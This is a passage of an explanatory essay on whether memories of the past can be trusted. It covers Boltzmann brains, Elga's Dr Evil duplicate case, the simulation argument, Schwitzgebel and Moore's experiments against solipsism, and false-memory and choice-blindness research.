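- If you thought many other faults were possible, such as failing eyesight or a different drug, and each was about equally likely to produce this label, you should conclude that something is wrong but not be confident about what.
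- If Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, you should conclude that you almost certainly did not take it. With 27 possible characters there are about 10¹⁴³ such strings, and nearly all are gibberish. A bottle with the wrong drug's label on it is a far better explanation.

You start from your earlier opinions about what might cause such a label, rather than from trust in your eyesight now, so your reasoning is never circular.

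The last version is probably closest to the case of Boltzmann brains. Norton points out that we remember the sun rising on each of the last 365 days. If the presence of a sunrise in each day's memory were set at random, independently of the other days, there would be 2³⁶⁵ possible patterns, or about 10¹¹⁰, and only one would match ours. He expects chance to produce mostly "batty brains" with chaotic memories. He admits that a brain would not need orderly memories if it believed it had them, but he thinks chance would rarely produce that belief either.

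Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary reasoning about probability makes theories dominated by Boltzmann brains very improbable, without Carroll's special rule against unstable theories. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, also uses probability theory to argue that the apparent evidence for such theories does not support them. Elga explains how this could work. If orderly experiences like ours are far rarer among Boltzmann brains than among ordinary people, having them is strong evidence that we are ordinary people in a universe too small to contain Boltzmann brains. This could hold even if our telescopes seem to show a large universe. Elga does not claim that it does hold, because the result depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own place in the universe.

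The rarity of orderly memories is evidence against a chance origin, but not against a creator or programmer who wants the memories to be orderly. Neither that rarity nor the charge of self-defeat helps rule out an undetectable swap. Suppose the woman spent Monday night in hospital and reads on Tuesday that the staff have been replacing sleeping patients with exact duplicates. If she concludes that she is a duplicate, she has no reason to doubt the newspaper, the hospital or the laws of physics. She may be wrong about who burnt the rice, but her evidence for the swap is as good as it was before. She therefore cannot dismiss the suspicion as self-defeating, and she will want to know how many patients the staff replaced.

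## Probability: how likely is it that one is a recent copy?

Suppose the newspaper reports that the hospital replaced 30 of its 100 patients, chosen at random, with duplicates on Monday night. The woman should then be about 30 per cent confident that she is a duplicate. Her clear memory of burning the rice shouldn't lower that figure, because she would have the memory either way. A passenger would reason the same way about her own suitcase if she heard that the airline had lost 30 of the 100 suitcases on her flight.

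The case is harder if the staff copied her but kept the original, so that two women with the same memories woke on Tuesday in identical rooms. She could then know everything that happened in the hospital, including which room the duplicate is in, and still not know which of the two women she is. She lacks a *self-locating belief*, a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. Chen illustrates the difference with John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he reads, he doesn't learn that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor.

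### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case of this kind comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is in a fortress on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has just made a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and the duplicate is reading the same message. Unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr Evil knows the Force never lies. If he were sure he was the original, he could ignore the threat, but Elga argues he can't be sure and should surrender.

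Elga's *indifference principle* applies to people in the same world whose experiences and apparent memories are indistinguishable from inside. Someone who knows he is one of these people, but not which, should give equal *credence*, or degree of belief, to being each of them. With one duplicate, Dr Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate. With N duplicates, his credence that he is one of them should be N/(N+1), or 90 per cent for nine and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

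Dr Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr Evil and ought to trust his memory. Elga replies that he should trust it only in part. If the Force can copy memories but can't invent them, his memories are accurate about what happened to Dr Evil. They don't show that it happened to him, because he knows that two people have these memories and one of them is wrong to think he lived through the events.

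We can't use the principle to work out how likely it is that any duplicates exist. Elga rejects the stronger claim that we should give equal credence to every situation that would feel the same. He finds it absurd because we would have to take the idea that we are brains in vats as seriously as our ordinary beliefs. He thinks we may reasonably give very little credence to a hypothesis that makes most of our beliefs about the world false. Russell's hypothesis that the world is five minutes old is of this kind, so the principle doesn't support it. Dr Evil's doubt is different because it fits everything he believes about the world and threatens only his belief about who he is in it.

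### Elga's argument

Elga supports the principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and they also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. Al knows the plan in advance, and in the morning both men wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
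2. If he learns that he is Al, it should stay at 10 per cent, because the coin made no difference to who he is.
3. If he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still stay at 10 per cent.

By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". By claim 3, "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a 90 per cent probability, each gets 45 per cent:

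| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

The columns are equal, so Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate.

Elga defends claim 3, the controversial one, by changing the story so that only one man wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what claim 3 describes. Elga says that the man who wakes has learnt nothing about the coin overnight, so he should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. If he were entitled to trust his memory of being Al, he could conclude that the coin had landed heads. Al would then know the evening before that whoever woke ought to be confident of heads, even though it had only a 10 per cent chance.

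Azhar and Guth (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find this argument circular, because the step about the coma is justified only if one already assumes equal credence. They still consider equal credence very reasonable when nothing favours either candidate. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people then see no reason to switch to the remaining door, although switching doubles their chance of winning.

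Elga is uneasy about a consequence of his principle. Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. He would then be confident that he was one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could then make millions.

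### Ignorance and chance

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), objects that Elga's principle treats uncertainty as risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to put an exact probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that not knowing which duplicate one is resembles the nuclear case, and that Elga's principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

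Weatherson answers the coma argument with an example about a horse race. Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die and bet on the horse with that number, so she thinks the probability that he rolled a two is one in six. She knows nothing about the six horses. Then she hears Mack celebrating. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the race. Similarly, when Al wakes in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite probability for being Al, he no longer has one for heads. Weatherson thinks a person need not keep a probability just because they have no reason to raise or lower it.

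He suggests that Al should have a range of credence instead, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.6 or even from 0 to 1, with the same range for being the duplicate. This treats the candidates alike without giving either a credence of exactly one half.

The same reasoning would undermine the woman's 30 per cent in the hospital, where only one person woke with her memories, and that is hard to accept. A nurse who knows only that the staff replaced 30 patients by lot should be 30 per cent confident that the patient in front of her is a duplicate. The woman knows everything the nurse knows. She also knows what it is like to be that patient, but she has no reason to think it would be different for a duplicate. Weatherson could reply that some passing thought or sensation might be evidence one way or the other, even if she can't tell which. But that seems to give her no better reason to depart from 30 per cent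 than the nurse has. Even if Weatherson is right, a range from 0 to 1 would not restore the woman's confidence that she is the original.

His other main objection concerns infinite numbers. Dr Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on their right legs. If Morgan learnt that her left number was 57, Elga's principle would make her certain that her right number was larger, since only 58 possible numbers are not larger and infinitely many are. If she learnt instead that her right number was 68, she would be certain that her left number was at least as large. So she knows in advance that learning either number would make her certain whether the right one is larger, but that her conclusion would depend on which number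 she learnt. Weatherson admits that this is not quite a contradiction, but he thinks that keeping the principle means giving up a plausible rule of reasoning. A similar problem arises even when infinitely many duplicates are merely possible, with a probability of zero.

Weatherson also notes that some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a person's evidence is what she knows. On their view, an original who knows that she burnt the rice has evidence that her duplicate lacks. This may be true, but, like reliabilism, it doesn't help a woman find out which of the two she is.

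### Simulated people

Few people have any reason to think that a hospital has copied them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave everyone a possible reason to wonder. Bostrom (2003) considered civilisations with enough computing power to run *ancestor simulations*, detailed simulations of the whole mental history of people like their own ancestors. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations would be:

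f = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1)

Here p is the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to gain this power, i is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and n is the average number each of them runs. The 1 stands for a civilisation's own unsimulated history. If one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors wants to run simulations, and each of those runs a million, then p × i × n is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

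The formula assumes that a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, and that people in a sufficiently detailed simulation are conscious. To get from the fraction to a credence, Bostrom also needs an indifference principle, and his is broader than Elga's. A simulated man who has never cooked rice or quarrelled with anyone is not the woman's subjective duplicate, so Elga's principle doesn't require her to consider that she might be him. Bostrom counts him anyway, because he has the same general kind of experience as she does.

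Harris points out in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate people like us, those that can almost never do so, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Bostrom sees no strong reason to favour any of the three, which suggests a credence of about one third that we are simulated. David Chalmers puts it at roughly 25 per cent. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a new argument that we are probably simulated, but denies that discovering many simulations, or running them ourselves, would have to make this more likely.

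None of this makes a recent beginning likely. If the woman's whole life has taken place in an ancestor simulation, she did live through a Monday there, and Chalmers holds that most of her everyday beliefs would be true. Her memories are false only if the simulation is new. Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, sees little reason to assume that simulations are usually long. The best way to make simulated people might be to grow them slowly on a simulated planet, but it might be easier to copy and vary a template, producing person after person in small worlds that last a few minutes. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024), he argues that if we are simulated, we should give significant credence to the possibility that the simulation is small or brief.

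### Five minutes against eighty years

How much a brief simulation matters depends on what we count. A life of 80 years contains about 8.4 million spans of five minutes. Suppose a programmer simulates just one five-minute span of the woman's life, starting with all the apparent memories she had at that point. If we count every span equally, the chance that she is in the simulated one is negligible, about one in 8.4 million. If we count only minds exactly like her present one, and the programmer has chosen the present five minutes, there are two such minds, and she should be 50 per cent confident that she is in the simulation.

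These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different states of knowledge. If she knows only that the programmer picked some span at random, he is very unlikely to have picked this one. But if she knows that he picked this one, the millions of other spans are irrelevant, because she can tell that she is not at present learning to walk or sitting an exam. The table assumes that her life also took place outside any simulation and that she knows what the programmer did:

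| What the programmer simulated | Probability that she is simulated now |
|---|---|
| One five-minute span of her life, chosen at random | About 1 in 8.4 million |
| These five minutes, once | 1 in 2 |
| These five minutes, 999 times | 999 in 1,000 |
| Her whole life, once | 1 in 2 |
| Every five-minute span of her life, once each | 1 in 2 |

The last two rows have the same total running time and give the same probability, so cutting a long simulation into short ones doesn't make it more likely that she is simulated. It does change what she would be wrong about, because a simulation of her whole life would include the quarrel, but one that starts on Tuesday morning would not.

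In practice nobody has told her that she has exact copies, so when she considers whether she might be simulated, she has to count people who only resemble her. It is unclear how close the resemblance must be. Counting people as alike whenever they are indistinguishable also causes a problem. In another of Weatherson's cases, a thousand duplicates of a student sit in coloured cells that shade gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so a student must give equal credence to being in either of two neighbouring cells. Repeating this step along the series means that a student who can see green walls has to take seriously the idea that she is in the red cell. To avoid this, Weatherson suggests counting two people as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same others.

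A wider problem is that indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives the example of a needle leaning at an unknown angle. If all angles from 0 to 90 degrees from the vertical are equally likely, the probability that it leans more than 60 degrees is one third. But a needle leaning at 60 degrees stands half as high as an upright one, so if all heights are equally likely, the probability is one half. Chen finds the same problem in cosmology. In a universe that lasts long enough, if we give equal credence to every stretch of time, we should expect to find ourselves in an almost featureless stretch. If we instead give equal credence to every brain with our experiences, we are probably Boltzmann brains.

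### One per cent

Schwitzgebel doesn't try to settle the disagreement over counting, but treats it as a reason for some doubt. He gives about 1 per cent credence to all radically sceptical possibilities together, though he would accept anything from 0.1 to 1 per cent, or even ten times more or less. He assigns roughly 0.1 per cent each to dreaming, to being in a small or unstable simulation, and to being badly wrong about his place in the universe, for instance because he is a Boltzmann brain. He reserves a little more for possibilities he has overlooked.

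He asks how sure he can be of each assumption that supports his belief that he is awake. He favours the theory that dreams are sketchier than waking life, but some experts disagree, so he allows a 20 per cent chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, he allows a 20 per cent chance that he often dreams of ordinary working days. Together these give a 4 per cent chance that he often has experiences like his present one while asleep, and he can't see how he could then be nearly certain that he is awake.

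Schwitzgebel says his figures are guesses, but anyone who wants a far smaller one has to be extremely confident about disputed questions concerning consciousness, computing and cosmology. His doubts also mostly avoid the charge of self-defeat. Someone in a sealed room who learns about the outside world only from video screens, and then sees footage of people laughing about having faked the footage, should not go back to trusting the screens. Schwitzgebel accepts that a high credence in one particular sceptical story may undermine itself, but thinks a low credence spread over many stories does not.

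He gives much less credence to stories that nothing in his experience suggests. He sees no good reason to assign even a 0.0001 per cent probability to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. An undetectable swap in an ordinary bedroom seems to belong in the same class. Without the newspaper report, the woman knows of no practice of copying sleepers from which to estimate her chance of being a copy.

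Schwitzgebel thinks a 1 per cent doubt should sometimes affect what people do. Walking across an empty campus after reading about dreams, he put the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3 per cent and took a leap in case he could fly. He valued flying at 100 units and a failed leap while awake at −0.1, and he put his chance of managing to fly in a dream at one half. On these figures, leaping was worth about 0.05 units, and walking on was worth slightly less than zero.

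Another time he was undecided between weeding his garden and reading Borges over a cup of tea. He rated both at 3 units, but most of the value of weeding lay in the future. A 1 per cent chance that the future would not arrive as expected lowered the value of weeding to 2.98 and of reading to 2.995, so he read. The same reasoning favours short-term benefits in any close decision. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* applies a related idea to charity. If most copies of us live in short simulations, helping others now does good many times over, because all the copies help too.

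These effects are small, and Schwitzgebel doesn't let remote possibilities dominate. A deity who will reward him enormously for weeding is no more likely than one who will reward him for leaving the weeds alone, so the two cancel out. His doubts didn't change his feelings much either. On a plane descending through fog, he worked out that the end of a brief simulation was more likely to kill him that day than a crash, but the crash still felt more real.

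### Is a simple history a fair assumption?

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue that instead of counting duplicates, we should use induction, predicting what we will experience from what we have experienced so far. On this view, a bias towards simple patterns keeps us from concluding that we are Boltzmann brains. They credit this idea to Hutter's earlier work and to Markus Müller, whose theory is about predicting a mind's next state from its present one. Under Elga's principle, by contrast, we should conclude that we probably are Boltzmann brains if the universe contains enough of them that are our exact duplicates.

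Their argument for needing a bias begins with a puzzle. A hidden rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it also maps 0 to 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three known cases, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Someone who gives every rule the same weight has therefore learnt nothing about the answer from those cases.

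Experience as a whole presents the same puzzle. A mind that gives equal weight to every possible sequence of experiences has no reason to expect its next experience to resemble its last. Even if the kitchen has looked orderly so far, such a mind should expect that order to dissolve immediately, as it would for a Boltzmann brain. The authors therefore think the problem arises even in a universe without Boltzmann brains.

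Knowing the laws of physics does not help. In the paper's thought experiment, a mind can even choose the laws, as long as entropy never falls, and starts with a gigabyte of memory whose contents it knows. If it treats all states of the rest of the universe as equally likely, its beliefs can never move more than a gigabyte away from complete disorder. That is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, far too little to assure it of any large-scale structure.

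This is a good reason to reject unlimited indifference, which Elga also rejects. It doesn't refute his own principle, which applies only among duplicates in the same world, so a person can still consider most worlds very improbable. The woman could use induction to decide what sort of hospital she is in and then divide her credence equally between the two patients.

Justifying the bias is harder. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that past success can't justify it, because predicting which patterns will succeed next is another puzzle of the same kind. Saying that simple patterns are more likely isn't enough either, since what counts as simple depends on the language we use to describe them. The rule "x plus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)", starting again from 0 after 18, also fits the three known cases but maps 0 to 9. It looks contrived to us, but in some languages it would have the shorter description.

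They propose that we should favour *accessible* patterns, meaning those that a short program could produce from the information we already have. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long but accessible to anyone with a copy or an internet connection. They prove that no other method can predict much better than this one unless it contains extra information about what will happen.

That is an impressive defence of the method as a way of predicting, but it doesn't show that the past was simple. A world that began five minutes ago in the right state would produce the same experiences from now on as a world with a long history, so the method predicts equally well in both. To conclude that there was a Monday, the woman must also assume that the history behind her best predictions happened.

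The assumption is still more reasonable than the alternatives. Giving every possible history equal weight is also an assumption, and it would prevent anyone from learning anything. But the woman in the hospital can't use a preference for simple histories to work out which of the two patients she is, because both patients can expect an ordinary Tuesday and the same history explains the memories of both.

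## Experiments on solipsism and on false memory

No experiment will tell the woman in the hospital which of the two patients she is, because her duplicate would do the same experiment and get the same result. Solipsism is easier to test. If only her own mind exists, nothing is better at arithmetic than she is, and she can check that with a calculator. Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015) spent a day on tests of this kind, which they describe in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*. Schwitzgebel was the doubter, and his doubts included whether Moore, his graduate student, existed.

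### Russell's hungry cat

They wanted to improve on an argument from Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell granted that nobody can prove that anything exists beyond his own experiences, but he thought that real objects explain those experiences better than a lifelong dream does. Suppose a cat goes out of sight and comes back hungry some hours later. If it exists only while Russell is looking at it, it is odd that it got hungrier while it didn't exist. And if the cat is only a set of coloured patches in his experience, it can't be hungry at all, because the only hunger he experiences is his own.

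Schwitzgebel and Moore find two weaknesses in Russell's argument that a world of real objects is a simpler hypothesis than solipsism. First, a world with billions of people and far more objects doesn't look simpler than a single stream of experience. Second, people dream of hungry cats when there is no cat. Russell answered that science can more or less explain dreams if there is a physical world, but the solipsist can offer an equally sketchy explanation, in which the cat is an imperfect projection of his own mind.

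Schwitzgebel and Moore kept Russell's idea that solipsism and the existence of an external world are competing explanations of experience, and looked for cases where the two hypotheses predict different things. Schwitzgebel allowed himself to rely on his present experience, his concepts, ordinary scientific reasoning and his memories since the session began, but he did not assume that he had existed the day before.

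One test of solipsism is whether anything can calculate, remember or plan better than the solipsist's conscious mind, because on his view there is nothing else to do it. This is a better test than whether experience obeys the will. Schwitzgebel tried willing the next card in a pack to be the queen of clubs and drew the ten of diamonds, but that isn't enough to refute solipsism, because a solipsist need not control his experiences, any more than he controls the colours he sees with his eyes shut.

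### Primes, lists and chess

| Test | Schwitzgebel | His apparent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from other numbers | 11 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 right |
| The same, with Roman numerals | 13 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 right |
| Remembering three-digit numbers | 7 of 20 | Moore's list: all 20 fitted its rule |
| Remembering groups of three letters | 8 of 20 | Moore's list: all 20 fitted its rule |
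| Speed chess | 2 wins, 1 draw | Moore: 17 wins |

In the first test, a spreadsheet generated four-digit numbers that were not multiples of 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel guessed in about two seconds whether each one was prime, got the spreadsheet's answers, and then worked out the correct answers by long division. He later found that the spreadsheet's two apparent mistakes were errors in his own calculations.

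A solipsist can accept laws that connect one experience directly with another. For instance, when Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes left, his view shifts right, and perhaps nothing outside his experience causes the shift. But the spreadsheet results would require a law that puts the word "prime" beside exactly those numerals that stand for primes. 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not, yet the numeral 1867 looks no more like 3023 than like 1387. Since Schwitzgebel could not see which numbers were prime and had not yet worked it out, it is hard to say what in his experience such a law could depend on.

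The memory test had to be indirect, because nobody can check a list against one he has forgotten. Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice, and Schwitzgebel could then recall seven. Moore then showed him what he said was the same list. If solipsism is true, the 13 forgotten numbers no longer existed anywhere, so this list should contain the seven he remembered and 13 others that matched the originals only by chance, and Schwitzgebel would not notice the difference.

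Moore had therefore made the list with a simple rule, which he explained only at the end. He had divided 1 by 2012, dropped the opening zeros and taken the digits three at a time, which gives 497, 017, 892 and so on. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that all 20 numbers on the second list fitted the rule. They included the seven he remembered from the first reading, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the first list had come from some other rule. So the first list almost certainly followed the same rule. The rule also determines the 13 numbers he had forgotten, so something had kept them fixed while they were absent from his mind.

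Moore made the second list in the same way, by taking every other letter of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, so that the opening words became IAE and DEM.

Schwitzgebel and Moore estimate that even if there were a billion simple rules, the chance that any of them would fit seven remembered items by accident is about one in a million. Their calculation counts a match only if the item is in the right place in the list. If places don't matter, the chance for the numbers is nearer one in 2,500, which is still small enough for their purpose. The solipsist could say that Schwitzgebel's mind invented the rule when Moore seemed to reveal it, and that this determined, backward in time, what he had heard earlier. Schwitzgebel and Moore call that a desperate move for anyone who wants to keep to normal scientific standards.

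In the chess games, each player had about five seconds a move. Schwitzgebel tried to win, but Moore kept finding good moves whose point Schwitzgebel saw only afterwards. He considers whether he dreamt them, and replies that the chess moves he remembers from dreams are vague or impossible. This is a slip, because he had agreed not to rely on memories from before that day. But he doesn't need the point about dreams, since the moves were good and something had to find them.

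When Schwitzgebel and Moore first posted the chess results on Schwitzgebel's blog in 2012, a reader objected that a mind can divide. The reader sometimes played chess alone and had once been surprised to find White a few turns from checkmate. Moore's skill, the reader suggested, might likewise belong to a part of Schwitzgebel's own mind. Schwitzgebel replied that if the skill was conscious, he should have been able to notice it, as the reader presumably could notice both sides' plans. If it was unconscious, then something existed besides his stream of conscious experience, and solipsism as he defined it was false.

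That definition makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. A solipsist who accepts that he has an unconscious mind can say that it did the sums and chose the chess moves. The tests still seem to be good evidence against the view that only conscious experience exists, and better evidence than Russell's cat. Moore adds in a footnote that Schwitzgebel is right to think that Moore exists, but that Moore has no such argument for Schwitzgebel's existence because Moore won nearly all the games.

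The tests cannot rule out that the world is new. Schwitzgebel and Moore assume that memory is sound from the start of the session, and explicitly set aside the possibility that the world began two seconds ago. Suppose it began after Moore apparently read the numbers but before he produced the second list. Schwitzgebel would come into being with seven numbers in his head, and Moore with a sheet of 20 that fits the rule. All the checks would succeed even though the first reading never happened, because one cause produced both the memory and the record, as with the copied diary. The tests also cannot rule out an undetectable swap, because a duplicate of Schwitzgebel would lose at chess too.

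### Lost in the shopping centre

The woman might hope to recognise a false memory by how it feels. Russell thought that people trust a recollection because it feels familiar. If false memories never felt familiar, she could test her memory of the quarrel by that feeling alone. Psychologists have some evidence on whether false memories feel familiar, because they have learnt how to give them to people.

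In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four events from their childhoods. Relatives had supplied three of the accounts, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five and an elderly woman rescued them. Six of the 24 came to report some memory of the invented event.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They excluded another 63 whose relatives thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre. The participants wrote down what they remembered of each story, then discussed it in two video interviews, with a week or two between stages. The interviewers were friendly but kept asking for more detail. By the researchers' count, 15 per cent had a false memory at the written stage, 19 per cent at the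 first interview and 35 per cent at the second. One participant who had remembered nothing the week before now described running downstairs into a shop and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt.

Reports of the true events rose as well, from 75 to 87 per cent. The interviews may have helped people remember, but the pressure that produced memories of an invented event could also have produced some false memories of real ones. A person might then be right that a childhood holiday happened without remembering it.

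Other researchers have suggested stranger events. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, review several of these studies:

| What the researchers suggested | Participants | Judged to have a false memory by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Spilling punch on a bride's parents, or a similar mishap | 51 | 25% |
| A serious animal attack, an accident or getting lost | 77 | 26% complete, another 30% partial |
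| A hot-air balloon ride, with a doctored photograph | 20 | 50% |
| A ride on a Viking ship, with a doctored photograph | 20 | 40% |
| Committing a crime between the ages of 11 and 14 | 60, some of whom heard about other events | 70% of those told of a crime, or 26–30% on a recount |

### What counts as a false memory?

The recount in the last row lowered the number of false memories so much because people can believe that something happened without remembering it. Most of us believe that we were born, and a few can picture the hospital, but nobody remembers being born. When other psychologists separated the participants who seemed to remember a crime from those who only believed it had happened or imagined it, more than half of the cases no longer counted as false memories.

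The Irish results depend on the same distinction. Before Murphy and colleagues revealed the trick, they asked the participants themselves whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14 per cent said yes, and another 52 per cent said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, re-examined the transcripts of the 43 people whom the researchers had judged to have false memories. They looked for six details of the invented story, such as crying and the elderly woman's help, and found that participants clearly recalled fewer than two on average. Fifty-eight per cent of those with supposedly partial memories did not recall being lost, nor did 20 per cent of those with supposedly full ones. About half described experiences that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. According to Drouin and colleagues, Andrews and Brewin conclude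 that the true rate of false memories might be as low as 4 per cent. In Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), Brewin warns that participants are more cautious about what they remember than the investigators who rate them.

Murphy and a colleague replied that some of the six details were badly chosen. One was the child's age, which none of the participants with full false memories mentioned, and which people seldom mention when they tell such a story. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply co-written by Loftus, adds that memory is reconstructive. True memories also lose details and pick up others from elsewhere, so a false memory need not match the researchers' script.

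The dispute is older than the Irish study. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes a pooled analysis of 423 reports from earlier experiments, which classed 22 per cent as full or robust false memories and 8.5 per cent as partial ones. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, found that 47 per cent of participants had some experience of remembering, but only 15 per cent were likely to have full memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the figure is higher than 15 per cent and that a few short, low-pressure interviews cannot show the full effect that suggestion could have.

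A court judging a witness needs to know which of these figures is right, but the woman needs only one clear case to establish that someone can seem to remember an event that never happened. Even 4 per cent of the Irish participants would be about five people. The more worrying criticism is that some participants may have had real experiences that their relatives had forgotten. But Murphy and colleagues found only three who reported the memory from the start and kept it after learning of the trick. The criticism is also less convincing for the balloon ride, because a parent would be less likely to forget that than a child being lost in a shop for a few minutes.

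### Do false memories feel different?

People in the Irish study who had a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for their true memories. They were also less willing to testify about it in court. When the researchers told all the participants that one of the four stories was false and asked them to pick it out, 85 per cent chose the right one, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

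But the participants voiced no suspicion until someone told them that one of the stories was false. Only then did they find it, and they had three true stories to compare it with. Faint memories from the age of five are common, so faintness alone would not have exposed the false one. If the woman was created this morning, she has no true memories of earlier days to compare with her memory of Monday. Her creator also supplied her memories of Sunday and of her wedding, and could have made them all equally clear.

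Other people also struggle to pick out false memories. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, showed 124 people videos of someone describing one true and one false emotional memory. They identified 61 per cent of the false memories, which by her analysis was no better than chance, and 53 per cent of those about committing a crime. Murphy and colleagues gave extracts from their interviews to 1,006 mock jurors without telling them that any of the stories might be false. Drouin and colleagues report that in 39 per cent of cases the jurors judged that the speaker was remembering the invented event.

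A computer may do better. In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, a program predicted whether people had recalled something correctly from the words they used to justify their answers. Both its predictions and those based on people's own confidence ratings were better than chance, so accurate and inaccurate memories tend to differ in ways that a program or a person can detect. But the researchers could train the program only because they already knew which answers were right, and a newly made mind has nobody to tell it which of its memories are accurate.

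Brain scans may help less than expected in telling false memories from true ones. *Evidence of memory from brain data* discusses a 2010 experiment in which a program learnt to recognise patterns of brain activity connected with remembering. The results suggest that when a false memory feels true, the brain activity may also look much like that of a true one.

### Defending the wrong photograph

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes an experiment suggesting that people can be wrong about what they did a few seconds earlier, as well as about their childhood. The researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then asked people to explain their choice, but on some trials they had secretly switched the photographs, so people were looking at the face they had rejected. In most of these trials, people did not report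 the switch and explained why they had chosen the rejected face, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. Their explanations were no different from the ones they gave for real choices on various measures, including how certain and how specific they were.

People who fail to notice the switch also come to like the substituted option more afterwards, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

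It is less clear how many people really fail to notice. In one experiment in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10 per cent of 87 adolescents reported the switch when it happened, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed something. In another experiment, which used toys, about half or more of the children in both the younger and older groups objected at once. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* concludes from participants' pupil measurements and behaviour that many detect the switch without reporting it. They may be embarrassed or assume the experimenter has made a mistake. Others may never have had a clear memory of the face they chose.

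Even if only some of the participants really miss the switch, those participants are wrong about their own recent past and can give reasons that support the mistake. This makes it hard to test a memory by asking whether the remembered action makes sense. The woman can explain why she quarrelled with her brother, but she could probably also have explained a quarrel that never happened. The two photographs do differ, though, so a more attentive participant could have noticed the switch, whereas an undetectable swap leaves no difference to notice.

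### A fear of the wrong cage

In these experiments people build the false memory or the false explanation themselves, after a suggestion or a trick. Neuroscientists have also produced a false memory by acting directly on the brain, so far in mice. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* explains the standard procedure they use. An experimenter puts a mouse in a new cage, lets it explore for a minute or two and then gives it an electric shock to the feet. The mouse freezes when it is next in that cage, and the experimenter concludes that it remembers.

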